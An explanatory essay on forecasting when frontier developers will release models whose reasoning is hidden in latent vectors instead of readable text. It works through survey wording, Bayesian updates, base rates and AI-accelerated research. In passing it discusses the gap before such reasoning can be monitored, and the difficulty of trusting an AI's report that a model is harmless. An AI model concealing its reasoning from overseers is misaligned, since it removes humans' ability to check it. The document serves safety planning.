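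Others think it is too early to settle for the modest approach. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. If that is right, a survey about the next two years and $10 million will systematically underrate the research that matters most. The team replies that people easily fool themselves when research lacks clear milestones. As an example, it cites its work on sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 improving on technical measures. It says it learned far more once it tried to use them for something.

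## Why are the ranges so wide?

Forecasts about hidden reasoning have wide ranges. The middle half of Metaculus' August 2025 forecast for a first neuralese release covered two years, and Amodei's bet on a reliable scan of AI systems covers five. Ranges for AI in general are often wider. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts a 25% chance on AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the middle half covers 18 years. Some of this width reflects ignorance about the future, and some depends on how people ask the question and who answers.

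### Disagreement and doubt

Readers can't infer how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree, or the other way round. If one expert is sure that adoption will come in 2028 and another is sure of 2040, they disagree by 12 years, whereas ten experts who all answer "between 2028 and 2040" agree but are all very unsure. Experts may agree because they have all read the same scenario, and an expert may give a narrow range out of overconfidence.

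*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much experts disagreed and how uncertain each expert was. The panel (LEAP) had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. On many questions, each expert gave a central estimate, a lower figure with a 25% chance of being too high, and an upper figure with a 25% chance of being too low. One question was what share of US sales of recently approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The middle half of the experts had central estimates between 10% and 50%. A typical expert's own range was almost as wide, from 10% to 43%.

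The two kinds of variation add up:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

Across all questions of this type, doubt within forecasts accounted for 49% of the total uncertainty and disagreement between forecasts for 51%. Looking only at the central estimates would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty.

Reports on large surveys often give another range, the confidence interval around the average answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The interval around their average forecast was narrower than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because more people answered, not because their predictions had converged. Quadrupling the number of respondents roughly halves such an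 interval, even if they disagree as much as before.

A market price doesn't show how much traders disagree or how unsure each of them is. Manifold's traders put the chance of latent-space reasoning by the start of 2028 at 57%. That price could come from traders who all believed 57%, or from two equally wealthy groups, one that believed 90% and one that believed 24%.

Published ranges can also leave out the chance that an event never happens. In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median date was 2050, with quartiles at 2039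 and 2065. For one person with exactly these views, the chance by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50% = 40%. It would reach 50% in about 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

### How wording moves the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

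Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs followed several about particular occupations, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated, and this order may have brought the hardest cases to mind.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs persists in the newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for jobs, 56 years apart. The forecast for tasks moved by five years between the previous survey and this one, so the choice of question made about eleven times as much difference as the extra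 year of AI progress.

Forecasts also depend on a smaller difference in wording, whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of its 2023 respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it within periods such as 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. Manifold's markets on hidden reasoning resemble the second format and Metaculus' question the first. The same effect would make Manifold's forecasts look later, but the two sites' forecasts are close, which suggests that the effect is smaller here or that other differences between the questions offset it.

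*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) describes the most extreme example, a survey about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they gave odds of 1 in some number. The effect is probably that large only for events that people consider very unlikely, so it is a stronger reason for caution about the smallest probabilities in a table of architectures than about a price near 50%.

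Wording can also mislead the people who write the questions. The first version of the LEAP report put the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23%. But titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still answer 23% because they expect 23% of the panel to misjudge it.

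In an example from titotal, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think there is a 90% chance that most of the panel would vote "rapid" if progress were rapid, and a 20% chance if it were not. The chance of a "rapid" vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%, well above the 23% chance they give to rapid progress itself. The LEAP team corrected the report but defended asking about the panel, because the answers can be scored later. That is reasonable, but it is still unclear which question the respondents thought they were answering.

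The ranges are wide partly because people disagree about what already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers who were all given the same definition of AGI. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Forecasts of neuralese are similarly affected, because Astra counts as neuralese under one market's rules but probably not under another's.

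### Secret designs

A developer may already have chosen the architecture for a model due next year. An employee who knows about the choice might give adoption a 95% chance, while an outsider with only public evidence gives it 40%. Both could be well calibrated. Publishing the design would remove the outsider's extra doubt without any new research.

Surveys reach few of the people with relevant knowledge. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% responded. Portfolio reports that frontier companies now publish less at these venues, so their staff are probably under-represented in the survey.

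Outside researchers who are given access to an AI company can't always publish what they find. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the research group METR reported that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, and those who trust it to different degrees will reach different forecasts from the same report.

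### Few forecasters, with shared sources

That report also shows how one piece of evidence can change many forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reviews the revisions that followed, including those by the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Zvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but complains that people should have made them months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. If METR turned out to be wrong, several of these forecasts would be wrong too.

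A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Manifold's latent-space market had 16 traders. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, they would be worth 16 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 1.9 independent ones. A thousand traders with the same correlation would be worth 2.0. Recruiting more people who read the same sources would barely help.

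When forecasters rely on the same sources, their forecasts look more certain than they are, because the errors they share don't show up as disagreement. A range should therefore often be wider than the spread of published estimates. Those estimates may also leave out the views of whole groups of people. Mother Jones describes the non-profits that focus on extreme risks from AI as a small world whose premises others still dispute, and much of the writing about neuralese comes from that world.

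LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can distinguish real changes of mind from changes in who answered, which they could not do with the Metaculus forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends LEAP's design for this reason.

### How accurate have forecasters been?

A track record would show how much to trust the ranges, but the record on AI is short. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast, from a group that included many junior AI professionals, was mostly right for benchmarks related to AI research. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute assembled 169 people, some experts in a field and others "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting events in general. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them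 on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, not all of which were about AI. The two groups did about equally well overall, so expertise in a subject gave no clear advantage.

More recent forecasts have underestimated the speed of progress. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

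Forecasts of a breakthrough in mathematics were further off. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven famous Millennium Prize Problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 thought AI was 27 years from solving a problem of this kind. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Understanding AI reported that in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude.

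If the proof counts, the 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.9² = 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But Murphy and colleagues found that many of the experts with low forecasts had the prize rules in mind, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Under those rules, no proof from late 2026 could qualify by the end of 2027. Some of the apparent error about AI may therefore be another effect of wording. A single event also can't show that someone's 10% forecasts are too low, since one in ten of them should come true.

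Testing whether ranges are wide enough takes even more data. If a forecaster gives ten 80% ranges, about eight should contain the true answer. A calibrated forecaster would still get six or fewer about 12% of the time, so a score of six is only weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow. Nobody has ten resolved questions about frontier developers adopting new forms of hidden reasoning. Benchmark scores are also easier to predict than adoption, because they start from a known value and usually follow a trend.

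### Techniques nobody has listed

A forecaster can only give probabilities to designs they have thought of. Someone who listed only looping and a latent chain of thought in 2025 would have missed the models that Wang's and Xiong's teams built in 2026, which write ordinary tokens but pass internal numbers along with them. *My AI Opinions* allows for surprises of all kinds by reserving some probability for dates after 2045, in case the whole argument is "fundamentally wrong".

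Another approach ignores the techniques altogether and asks only how long people have tried without success. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes a report that did this for AGI. It gave a best guess of 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. In the simplest version of the method, after n years without an event, the chance of seeing it within the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

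Suppose no frontier developer has yet released a model with a latent chain of thought. If we count from 2024, the year of the Coconut paper, there have been three years without a release, which gives a 4 ÷ 8 = 50% chance of one by the end of 2030. If we count from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, there have been ten, and the chance is 4 ÷ 15 ≈ 27%. Karnofsky says the starting date mattered less than one might expect for AGI, which people have pursued for much longer. Latent reasoning has such a short history that using the later starting date nearly doubles the estimate.

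Karnofsky also points out that no established field of experts studies forecasts of this kind. People who know how transformers work may have no special skill at judging what companies will do with them.

### Choices that respond to forecasts

AI Impacts avoided part of this difficulty by telling its respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. People forecasting adoption also have to account for what labs will choose to do.

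Forecasts can affect what developers choose. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that developers will adopt a latent chain of thought by 2030 if they make no agreement about readable reasoning, and a 20% chance if they do. With a 40% chance of an agreement, the overall forecast is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If publishing this figure alarms enough people to raise the chance of an agreement to 60%, the correct forecast falls to 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, even if 50% was correct before publication.

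Expectations of a race can also make one more likely. Pachocki disclosed the approximate depth of OpenAI's models to try to reduce that risk.

Public pressure adds to the uncertainty because nobody knows how strong it will be. Zvi warns that collective action by labs or governments, including a pause, would push back forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasters can publish the 70% and the 20% separately. Both figures can stay correct when the chance of an agreement changes, and the gap between them shows how much difference an agreement would make.

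### Multiplying the steps

Splitting a forecast into steps in this way makes the reasoning easier to check, but it can also produce misleadingly small numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043, AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had already happened:

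| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
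| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, and no single step makes it that low. Even if the least likely step, the $25 limit, were certain, the product would be only 2.5%. Ten steps at 80% each would give 11%, and ten at 90% each would give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result.

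One critic objected that the list requires success at every step, even though a big success in one area could make up for a failure in another. If algorithms turned out far more efficient than expected, for example, cheap AI would not need such good chips. The critic compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average at 1 in 32, because each number has a 50% chance of being above its own average. The correct answer is 50%, because a high number can offset a low one.

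Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which already allow for such connections. For example, they assumed that a world on track for this kind of AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also described the steps in general terms to avoid ruling out other routes.

The defence is right that the chance of A and B is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely the two are related. It is less convincing about the inputs, because it is very hard to imagine a world in which nine earlier steps have all succeeded and estimate the tenth afresh. "By 2043" also covers very different arrival dates for the algorithms. AI has 13 years to learn nearly every job if they arrive in 2030, but two if they arrive in 2041. One co-author accepted in the discussion that the learning step depends heavily on this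 date.

Their target is also unusually demanding, since it includes physical work, low prices and large-scale deployment. The 0.4% therefore doesn't directly contradict Zvi, who in November 2026 saw a substantial chance that AI could automate AI research or do all digital tasks in 2027.

The same problem arises with hidden reasoning. Suppose a latent chain of thought has to work in large models (60%), be worth using if it works (60%), be acceptable to a developer's safety team (60%) and reach the public by 2030 (80%). Multiplying these gives about 17%. Suppose also that passing vectors alongside the text is another route to deep hidden reasoning, with the same 17% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83² ≈ 31%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is still 17%. A forecaster who multiplies the steps of only one route will get 17%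 in both cases.

### Mixing three assumptions

A forecaster can also describe several scenarios and average the forecasts that follow from them, instead of multiplying the probabilities of steps. The example below is a forecast of when a frontier developer will first release a model with a latent chain of thought. All the inputs are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that the release happens eventually and is equally likely at any time within each period.

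| When does hidden reasoning pay off? | Weight | Release comes in | Middle 80% of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With current methods | 30% | 2027–2030 | 3.2 years |
| After a better training method | 50% | 2029–2038 | 8 years |
| Only with very different hardware | 20% | 2035–2064 | 24 years |

The first assumption adds 7.5 percentage points a year (30 ÷ 4) from 2027 to 2030. The second adds 5 points a year, and the third about 0.67. The total reaches 10% around the end of April 2028, 50% at the start of 2033 and 90% at the start of 2050. The combined 80% range is therefore almost 22 years wide.

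If an experiment proved that current methods are enough, the range would shrink from 22 years to 3.2. If it proved that a better training method was necessary and sufficient, the range would shrink to 8 years. But if it proved that only different hardware would work, the range would grow to 24 years, even though the forecaster had learned something important. The average width after such an experiment, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 24 ≈ 9.8 years, less than half the original.

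Ruling out even one assumption can narrow the range a great deal. The hardware assumption has only a 20% weight, but removing it cuts the width of the range by more than half, to a little over nine years (early 2028 to spring 2037). The other two assumptions then have weights of 37.5% and 62.5%.

The forecaster's weights matter almost as much. Moving five percentage points from the hardware assumption to the training assumption brings the upper end forward from 2050 to 2045. The same 22-year range could come from a group of ten experts in which three are sure of the first assumption, five of the second and two of the third. A reader could not tell from the range alone whether to look for a decisive experiment or to ask the experts why they disagree.

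## How should an estimate change when capabilities change?

An experiment that settled which assumption was right would immediately narrow a forecast, but most new evidence only makes adoption somewhat more or less likely. Forecasters therefore need a way to decide how much to change their estimates. They also need a starting estimate, which is hard to get for something that has never happened, and a way to account for research that is speeding up.

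### One update, worked in odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 25% means odds of 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely under either hypothesis, so it should not change the estimate, however impressive it looks.

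As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a frontier developer will release a model with a latent chain of thought by the end of 2030. In 2027, a lab reports that a 100-billion-parameter model of this kind beat an otherwise identical model that reasons in text. The forecaster had put the chance of such a result that year at 60% if the release was coming by the end of 2030, and 15% if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, and the probability rises to 4/7, or about 57%.

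The same inputs also determine how the forecaster should update if no such result appears. The ratio is then 40 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.47, and the probability falls to about 14%. People often skip this update because no event prompts it, but Greenblatt (2025) made one in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced models that could complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. Progress turned out only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps, and Greenblatt treated that as evidence.

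### When the result may be contaminated

A model can score well because the test questions leaked into its training data, as UK AISI warned might have happened with Astra's maths results. Suppose the forecaster sees a 40% chance that this happened in the lab's test, and thinks a contaminated test would produce such a good result 80% of the time, whether or not adoption is coming. The two chances become

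- if adoption is coming: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 80% = 68%
- if it is not: 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%

The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.7, so the new probability is 36% instead of 57%. A 40% chance of contamination removes about two-thirds of the update because a contaminated test produces good results so easily.

If the lab then repeats the test with newly written questions and gets the same result, the forecaster can go back to a ratio of about 4. Multiplying the two ratios to get almost 7 would be a mistake, because both tests measure the same ability in the same model.

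### A starting point without a track record

No frontier model with a latent chain of thought has been released, so the 25% must be based on something other than a count of past releases. Karnofsky's method counts years of failure and uses the formula m ÷ (n + m + 1). It goes back to the mathematician Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far.

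Tom Davidson, who wrote the underlying report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, points out a serious problem with this formula. It assumes a 50% chance of success in the very first year. For AGI, that would have meant a 91% chance within ten years of the field's start in 1956. Davidson's alternative, a semi-informative prior, lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, f. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is, in the simplest version,

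1 ÷ (1/f + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives the earlier formula back.

To choose f for AGI, Davidson looked at comparable projects, including 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to develop and famous mathematical conjectures that had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson settled on roughly 1/300, with a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, but stressed that the arguments for these numbers were weak. Given 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15) ≈ 4%.

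A latent chain of thought is a much smaller step than AGI, so it needs a higher first-trial probability. A forecaster could set it by checking how long other techniques took to get from a first paper to a frontier model. Suppose this suggests f = 1/10, which implies a 50% chance of a release within the first nine years. If 2024, 2025 and 2026 count as failures, the chance of a release in 2027 is 1/13, or about 8%, and the chance by the end of 2030 is 4 ÷ (10 + 3 + 3) = 25%. If 2027 also passes without a release, the chance by the end of 2030 falls to 3/16, or about 19%.

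The lower first-trial probability also makes the estimate less sensitive to the start date. Counting from the first transformer in 2017 gives 4/23, or 17%. With f = 1/2, the same change of start date cut the estimate from 50% to 27%.

Forecasters must separately choose how quickly failures should lower the first guess. The simplest version treats the guess as one imagined success among 1/f imagined trials. Someone less sure of the guess can count half a success among half as many trials, which makes every real failure count double. This would lower the chance for 2027 from 1/13 to 1/16. Davidson found that reasonable choices here made little difference to the estimate for AGI, while the first-trial probability made a large difference.

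The method leaves out everything people know about the technology itself, including how close it is. Davidson lists this as a weakness, and it is a bigger weakness here than for AGI because researchers can test latent reasoning directly.

### Counting research in place of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort if researchers get more done in some years than in others. In the table, f is still 1/10 and there are still three past failures, but each trial is one year of research at the old pace, so doubling the pace gives two trials per calendar year.

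| Pace of research from 2027 | Chance of a release by the end of 2030 | Date at which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25% | End of 2038 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 30% | Early 2036 |
| Twice as fast | 40% | End of 2032 |
| Three times as fast | 50% | End of 2030 |

Even odds always take 12 more trials, so doubling the pace halves the wait from 12 years to 6.

Open Philanthropy's report counts trials more cautiously, adding one each time the total research ever done on the problem grows by 1%. It assumes that each 1% increase achieves about as much as the last. The total for AI has been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for US research in general. AI therefore gets about two and a half times as many trials a year, which raises the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

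A single doubling of effort matters less on this clock. Suppose the total research on latent reasoning has been growing by 20% a year, and count each 20% rise as one trial. Twelve trials take 12 years, in which the total grows about ninefold. If researchers suddenly start doing twice as much each year as they otherwise would have, the total rises by 40% in the first year, but by only 34% in the second and 31% in the third, because each year's work is added to a larger total. The total then takes 8.8 years to grow ninefold, so even odds come in autumn 2035, three years later than on the simple clock. Only effort that keeps accelerating would bring the date much closer.

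### How much faster is research going?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public estimate, a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

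Most of the public evidence comes from scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, these scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. At a pace of 1.4, the simple clock reaches even odds of a latent chain of thought in mid-2035.

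METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is redacted, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

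Staff report even larger gains in surveys, but these surveys deserve little weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

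People are also bad at judging their own speed. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR experiment from spring 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their speed. If staff would report huge gains whether the true pace was 1.3 or 2, the likelihood ratio of their reports is close to 1.

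### How the AI Futures Project responded

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, which fits METR's numbers, since 80% of one doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

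All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029.

Under Bayes' rule, a surprise of this size can overturn a model, but it should count for less if the measurement may be unreliable. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the old model, which gave the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and put the other 20% on a rival model that gave it a 40% chance. If the forecaster takes the measurement at face value, confidence in the old model should fall to 29%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the measurement is misleading, and that a misleading measurement would show such a speed-up half the time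 under either model. Confidence in the old model should then fall only to 62%. Two careful people could therefore read METR's report and disagree about whether to abandon the model only because one trusts the measurement more than the other.

How much METR's report should change someone's estimate also depends on what they expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Its own author had already moved to short timelines and made only minor changes. Anyone who changes their estimate because of METR's report, and then again because the AI Futures Project changed its own, would count the report twice, since it was that group's biggest single source.

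In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling of speed without faster growth in compute is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute already limits research tightly, but much weaker evidence about whether compute will become the limit later. That possible limit matters for hidden reasoning because testing a new architecture at frontier scale takes a large training run, however quickly researchers develop the ideas.

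### What faster research implies for opaque designs

METR did not study architecture, so its report is relevant to hidden reasoning mainly as evidence of how fast research is progressing. In the example above, the chance of a latent chain of thought by the end of 2030 would rise from 25% to 40% if latent-reasoning research sped up as much as Anthropic's overall progress.

Faster progress could make the adoption of an opaque architecture happen sooner and still lower the chance that it comes before transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster used to expect transformative AI in five years. At one trial a year, that allowed five trials and a 5 ÷ 17 ≈ 29% chance of adoption first. The forecaster now expects transformative AI in 18 months, with research going twice as fast. That allows only three trials, so the chance falls to 3 ÷ 15 = 20%. Short timelines are therefore a modest reason to bet "yes"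 in Roger's market, which asks whether early transformative AI will think mainly in text, even for someone who now expects adoption sooner.

The AI Futures Project's forecast has a larger effect on dates after 2027. If AI researchers replaced human ones that year, the years to 2030 might produce as much research as a century at the old pace. The formula would then give 100 ÷ 112 ≈ 89%. This is too high, because latent chains of thought may never beat text at a similar cost, however much research is done. Suppose the forecaster had given that possibility a 20% chance in 2024. Three years of failure raise it to 25%, since failure is certain if the method can never work and 75% likely if it can. The chance of success by 2030 is then 0.75 × 89% ≈ 67%, and it cannot exceed 75% without direct evidence that the method works.

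These forecasts also assume that companies continue at full speed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown among frontier labs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. A slowdown would delay new architectures along with other AI development, unless its terms treated opaque designs differently.

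### Could AI speed up readability as much?

AI can also help researchers learn to read models. Suppose that, at the old pace, a usable latent chain of thought is six years away and a reliable way to read one is eight years away. Developers would then have opaque models for two years before anyone could read them reliably.

| Speed-up for latent reasoning | Speed-up for reading it | Latent reasoning arrives after | Reading it arrives after | Gap |
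|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 3 years | 6.2 years | 3.2 years |

The gap shortens if all the research speeds up equally, but it can lengthen if some of the research speeds up more than the rest. To keep the gap at two years, research on reading models would have to go at least 1.6 times as fast.

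There is some reason to expect the unequal case. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and latent reasoning has clear measures of success, such as test scores per unit of compute. Explanations of a model's thoughts are much harder to score for truth, as the work on natural language autoencoders shows. Audits for a planted motive are an exception because the researchers know the right answer in advance, so progress on these may speed up about as much as anything else in AI.

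Automated interpretability research would also raise a problem of trust. If an AI system reports that a new model's hidden reasoning is harmless, people need a way to check the report without relying on a system they can't read. 80,000 Hours adds that a faster development cycle leaves less time to verify each model before it helps build the next one.

Before forecasters shorten an old estimate to reflect faster research, they should check whether it already assumed a speed-up. Amodei bet on a reliable scan of AI systems by 2030–2035. If he had assumed that research would continue at its old pace, and it now went twice as fast, the early end of that range would move to mid-2028. But he also expected enormously capable AI in 2026 or 2027, so his estimate may already have included its help.

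### Stay near the base rate, or move fast?

People who favour small updates can point to how often forecasts reverse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that while the AI Futures Project was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI begins to improve itself very quickly, moved from 2027 to 2028. By November 2026, the same group was again forecasting an intelligence explosion in 2027. A single reversal may be the right response to changing evidence, but a forecaster whose estimates regularly swing and then return is probably reacting to noise.

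Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the popular trends imply. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than those trends predicted. This doesn't contradict METR, which measured well-specified tasks at a different company, but it suggests that assuming a doubling on benchmarks has doubled the speed of all research, including research on new architectures, is risky.

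One argument for changing the estimate quickly is that the base rate contains little information. Three years of failure are weak evidence, much as Karnofsky argues that a few decades without transformative AI do little to show that it won't come in the next few decades. The first-trial probability of 1/10 is also a rough guess. A single direct result with a likelihood ratio of 4 should therefore count for more than the whole record so far.

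Waiting for certainty is also risky when something grows exponentially. Zvi notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can lead to dramatically different dates. He advises making plans that work whether or not 2027 is decisive, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. The same advice applies to hidden reasoning. A developer who sees a 25% chance that opaque models will be adopted can prepare to monitor them without first convincing itself that the chance is 60%.

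How much and how quickly to change an adoption estimate should depend more on the kind of evidence than on a general preference for caution or speed. METR's report is indirect evidence. It affects the estimate by changing the expected pace of research, so it justifies a moderate change. A successful latent chain of thought in a very large model would be direct evidence and would justify a large change within days.

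### A procedure for updating

1. Write down the date and the evidence behind the estimate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, did this when Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They listed new data and a faster trend, but also a judgement. Kokotajlo had lowered the length of task such an AI must be able to do from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone accounts for log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6 months, so readers can see how much of the move to question.

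2. Fix the wording, including the companies, the deadline and the number of unreadable steps. If the question has to change, keep the old version alongside the new one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added methods based on programmers' speed-up and company revenue, because nobody could say what length of task corresponded to full automation of coding. Their forecast hardly moved, and readers could tell that the method had changed more than the outlook.

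3. Name the indicators before the results come in, and state how likely each one is if adoption is coming and if it is not. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

4. Forecast first use separately from degree of use.

5. Score the forecast when the deadline arrives.

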